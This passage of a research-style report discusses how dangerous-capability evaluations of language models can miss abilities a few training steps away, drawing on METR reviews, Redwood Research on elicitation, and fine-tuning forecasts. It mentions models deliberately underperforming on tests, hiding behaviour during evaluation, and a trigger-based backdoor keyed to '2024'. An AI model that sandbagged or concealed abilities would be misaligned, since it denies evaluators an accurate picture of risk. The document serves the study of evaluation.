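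For the next version, Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview. It also ran a few of its own tests over ten business days by sending prompts to the model through an interface. Prompting can show what a model does now, but not how quickly it would learn to do something else.

By November the argument from capabilities was weaker for automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automating research.

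In an earlier case, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached the top of the scale on most of Anthropic's autonomy tests, so the company relied on a survey of 16 employees, as METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* describes. The survey's wording explicitly allowed for later gains from three months of modest improvements to scaffolding or tools, but not for gains from further training of the model.

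METR (2026) considered the survey poor evidence, partly because the sample was small and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". It still agreed that the risk was very low because of further evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own evaluations and the absence of public reports that the model had automated research in any key field. Such evidence is useful, but it comes too late to inform the decision to release a model.

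### When elicitation sets a limit on risk

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* examines what a developer has to assume before treating a test result as an upper limit. Redwood, a research group that works on AI safety, distinguishes two purposes of elicitation:

- Human-bounding elicitation estimates the most that people could get from a model by prompting it, building scaffolds around it or fine-tuning it.
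- Generalization-bounding elicitation estimates the most dangerous behaviour that the model might show by itself once it is in use, including behaviour that it hid during testing.

Redwood mostly discusses the second purpose, in cases where the model and its surroundings stay fixed. A partial circuit is harmless then because nothing adds the missing part.

When other people can train the model, Redwood judges an evaluation by whether the evaluators are more capable than the people they stand in for. A team of 100 full-time contractors probably has more skill and labour than the likely pool of lone terrorists. It can also use any new fine-tuning method that researchers publish. But a developer that releases a model's weights cannot test in advance for everything the research community might do with them.

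Redwood argues that fine-tuning should remove deliberate underperformance quickly. "Do not underperform" is a simple rule, so a model should need few examples to learn it. An appendix extends this argument to other kinds of underperformance. If little information separates the test from a situation in which the model does well, a few examples may be enough to make it do well on the test too. The argument fits the evidence from password-locked models, but it depends on the model already doing well in some situation, and a model with a partial circuit does not.

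Several of Redwood's reasons for doubting fine-tuning apply more strongly to partial circuits:

- Demonstrations are expensive, and a handful may not be enough.
- Human demonstrations may teach a strategy that doesn't suit the model. On one set of research tasks, AI agents checked their score about eight times as often as human experts did.
- Stress tests with planted abilities can check recovery only up to a level of performance that researchers can already observe.

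Evaluators who want to know what a model can already do may keep their training tasks different from the test, so that fine-tuning doesn't teach the answers. Redwood suggests that even GPT-2, a weak model from 2019, could learn through fine-tuning to behave harmfully whenever "2024" appeared in a prompt. To assess a partial circuit, however, evaluators need to measure what the model learns during the test. If 50 examples can teach a model a dangerous skill, outsiders may be able to teach it too. The two purposes need different experiments, and a developer that runs only the first kind could dismiss an important warning as a flaw in the test.

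### Two models that score zero

In the earlier EDL example, one model (the near model) absorbs about 5 bits of generalizable information during fine-tuning, and the other (the far model) absorbs about 20,000. If a dangerous task requires five correct answers in a row, and both models initially give each correct answer a probability of 1 in 16, each would complete the task about once in a million attempts. Any practical test would therefore score both at zero.

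The table shows their chances of completing the task after fine-tuning, using the same learning curves as before.

| Fine-tuning examples | Near model | Far model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% | 0.0001% |
| 100 | 71% | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 71% | 0.0004% |
| 5,000 | 71% | 0.08% |
| 9,000 | 71% | 18% |
| 10,000 | 71% | 71% |

A budget of 100 examples distinguishes the models perfectly, but with 10,000 they look the same. The smaller budget is better for finding out which model is closer to having the ability. However, an evaluation with that budget would show no sign of the ability in the other model, even though a modestly funded group could collect 10,000 examples and bring it out.

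Developers sometimes argue from comparisons between models. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 concludes that the model does not advance the capability frontier beyond the company's most capable one. If such a comparison uses only existing performance, it could make a model that is close to gaining a new capability look as safe as one that is far from it.

Partial credit would give an earlier warning about the far model. After 1,000 examples, its probability of giving each correct answer has risen only from 6.3% to 8.2%, but its loss has fallen by a tenth of its eventual drop. An evaluator who extended this trend in a straight line would correctly predict success at 10,000 examples, although real learning curves are rarely this straight.

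A parity network gives no such warning, because its accuracy and loss both stay almost flat until it has found the last digits. A failed fine-tuning attempt therefore shows only that one method did not work with one data mixture and one budget.

### Ways to get an earlier warning

Charlie Snell and colleagues (2024) proposed using weaker models to forecast stronger ones in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*. They noticed that fine-tuning on a task allows smaller models to do better than chance, and that more fine-tuning data moves this point to still smaller models. Their method has three steps:

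1. Fine-tune models of several sizes on different amounts of data from the task.
2. Fit a curve showing how the point of emergence moves as the amount of data changes.
3. Extend the curve to almost no data, to predict when a larger model will succeed from a few examples in its prompt.

They tested the method on four language benchmarks where researchers already knew when emergence had occurred. In some cases it made accurate predictions for models trained with up to four times the computing power of the largest model used for the forecast. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2024 that the computing power used to train leading models was growing by a factor of about four to five each year. At that rate, the method would give slightly less than a year's warning.

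This is a useful lead, but it depends on a regular relationship between fine-tuning data and emergence. With a parity-like circuit, accuracy could remain at chance for every model size and amount of data in the first step, leaving no curve to fit. Networks of the same size also vary randomly, as Zhao and colleagues documented, so a reliable forecast may need several training runs at each size. The method also predicts what a larger model will do without fine-tuning. Evaluators who want to know how close an existing model is to an ability would learn more from the fine-tuning results themselves.

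Looking inside the model could provide a warning even when scores are flat, as Dong's dating method did for the induction circuit. But evaluators have to know which parts to look for, and nobody has a list of the parts needed for a skill such as designing a pathogen.

EDL can measure the difference between the near model and the far model, but only if the evaluator keeps training until the model succeeds. Suppose the evaluator stops after 100 examples and uses the loss at that point as the final loss. The near model's EDL is still about 5 bits, but the far model's is only about 2 bits because that model has hardly learned anything. Without the final scores, the far model would seem closer. Training until the model succeeds also means that evaluators must create a model with the dangerous ability and keep it secure.

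Repeated testing is simpler. Redwood recommends it when fine-tuning methods and scaffolds keep improving, as long as the model stays on the developer's own servers. Testing every 1,000 examples would work well for the far model, because its score rises noticeably before training is complete. It would give little warning for the near model, which needs only three examples, so evaluators would have to fine-tune that model before its release to discover the danger.

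### The case for the current approach

Evaluations that include fine-tuning may already catch most gains that require little training. If most of these gains come from complete circuits, as in password-locked models and with opening cues, a moderate amount of fine-tuning should reveal them. OpenAI's experiment with gpt-oss is also reassuring, since a determined attempt to build dangerous abilities did not take the model past o3. Developers also train their models constantly, which gives them many chances to notice an ability that is only a few training steps away. They are more likely to notice useful skills such as programming than dangerous ones that nobody is trying to improve.

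Partial circuits may also matter less in language models than in artificial tasks. A modest margin would cover Dong's lowest estimate for four missing parts, a 2.5-fold increase in training. Developers would be unlikely to accept a margin large enough to cover the highest estimate for language models, about 55-fold.

Large margins have drawbacks. If a developer allowed for a twentyfold increase in training compute, the upper part of Davidson and colleagues' range, it would have to treat a model as dangerous about two years before training was expected to reach that scale. A fivefold margin would bring the restrictions forward by about one year. During that time, the developer might refuse legitimate requests from biologists or delay a useful model. If every new model fell within the margin, developers could also no longer use the threshold to decide which ones needed the most protection.

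Redwood accepts simplifying approximations if companies explain and justify them. One reasonable approximation would be to set the fine-tuning budget according to who can train the model next. A developer that keeps the model on its own servers can match the budget to its planned updates and test again before each release. If it publishes the weights, it needs to allow for outsiders who have more time than the evaluators did, because it cannot recall downloaded copies.
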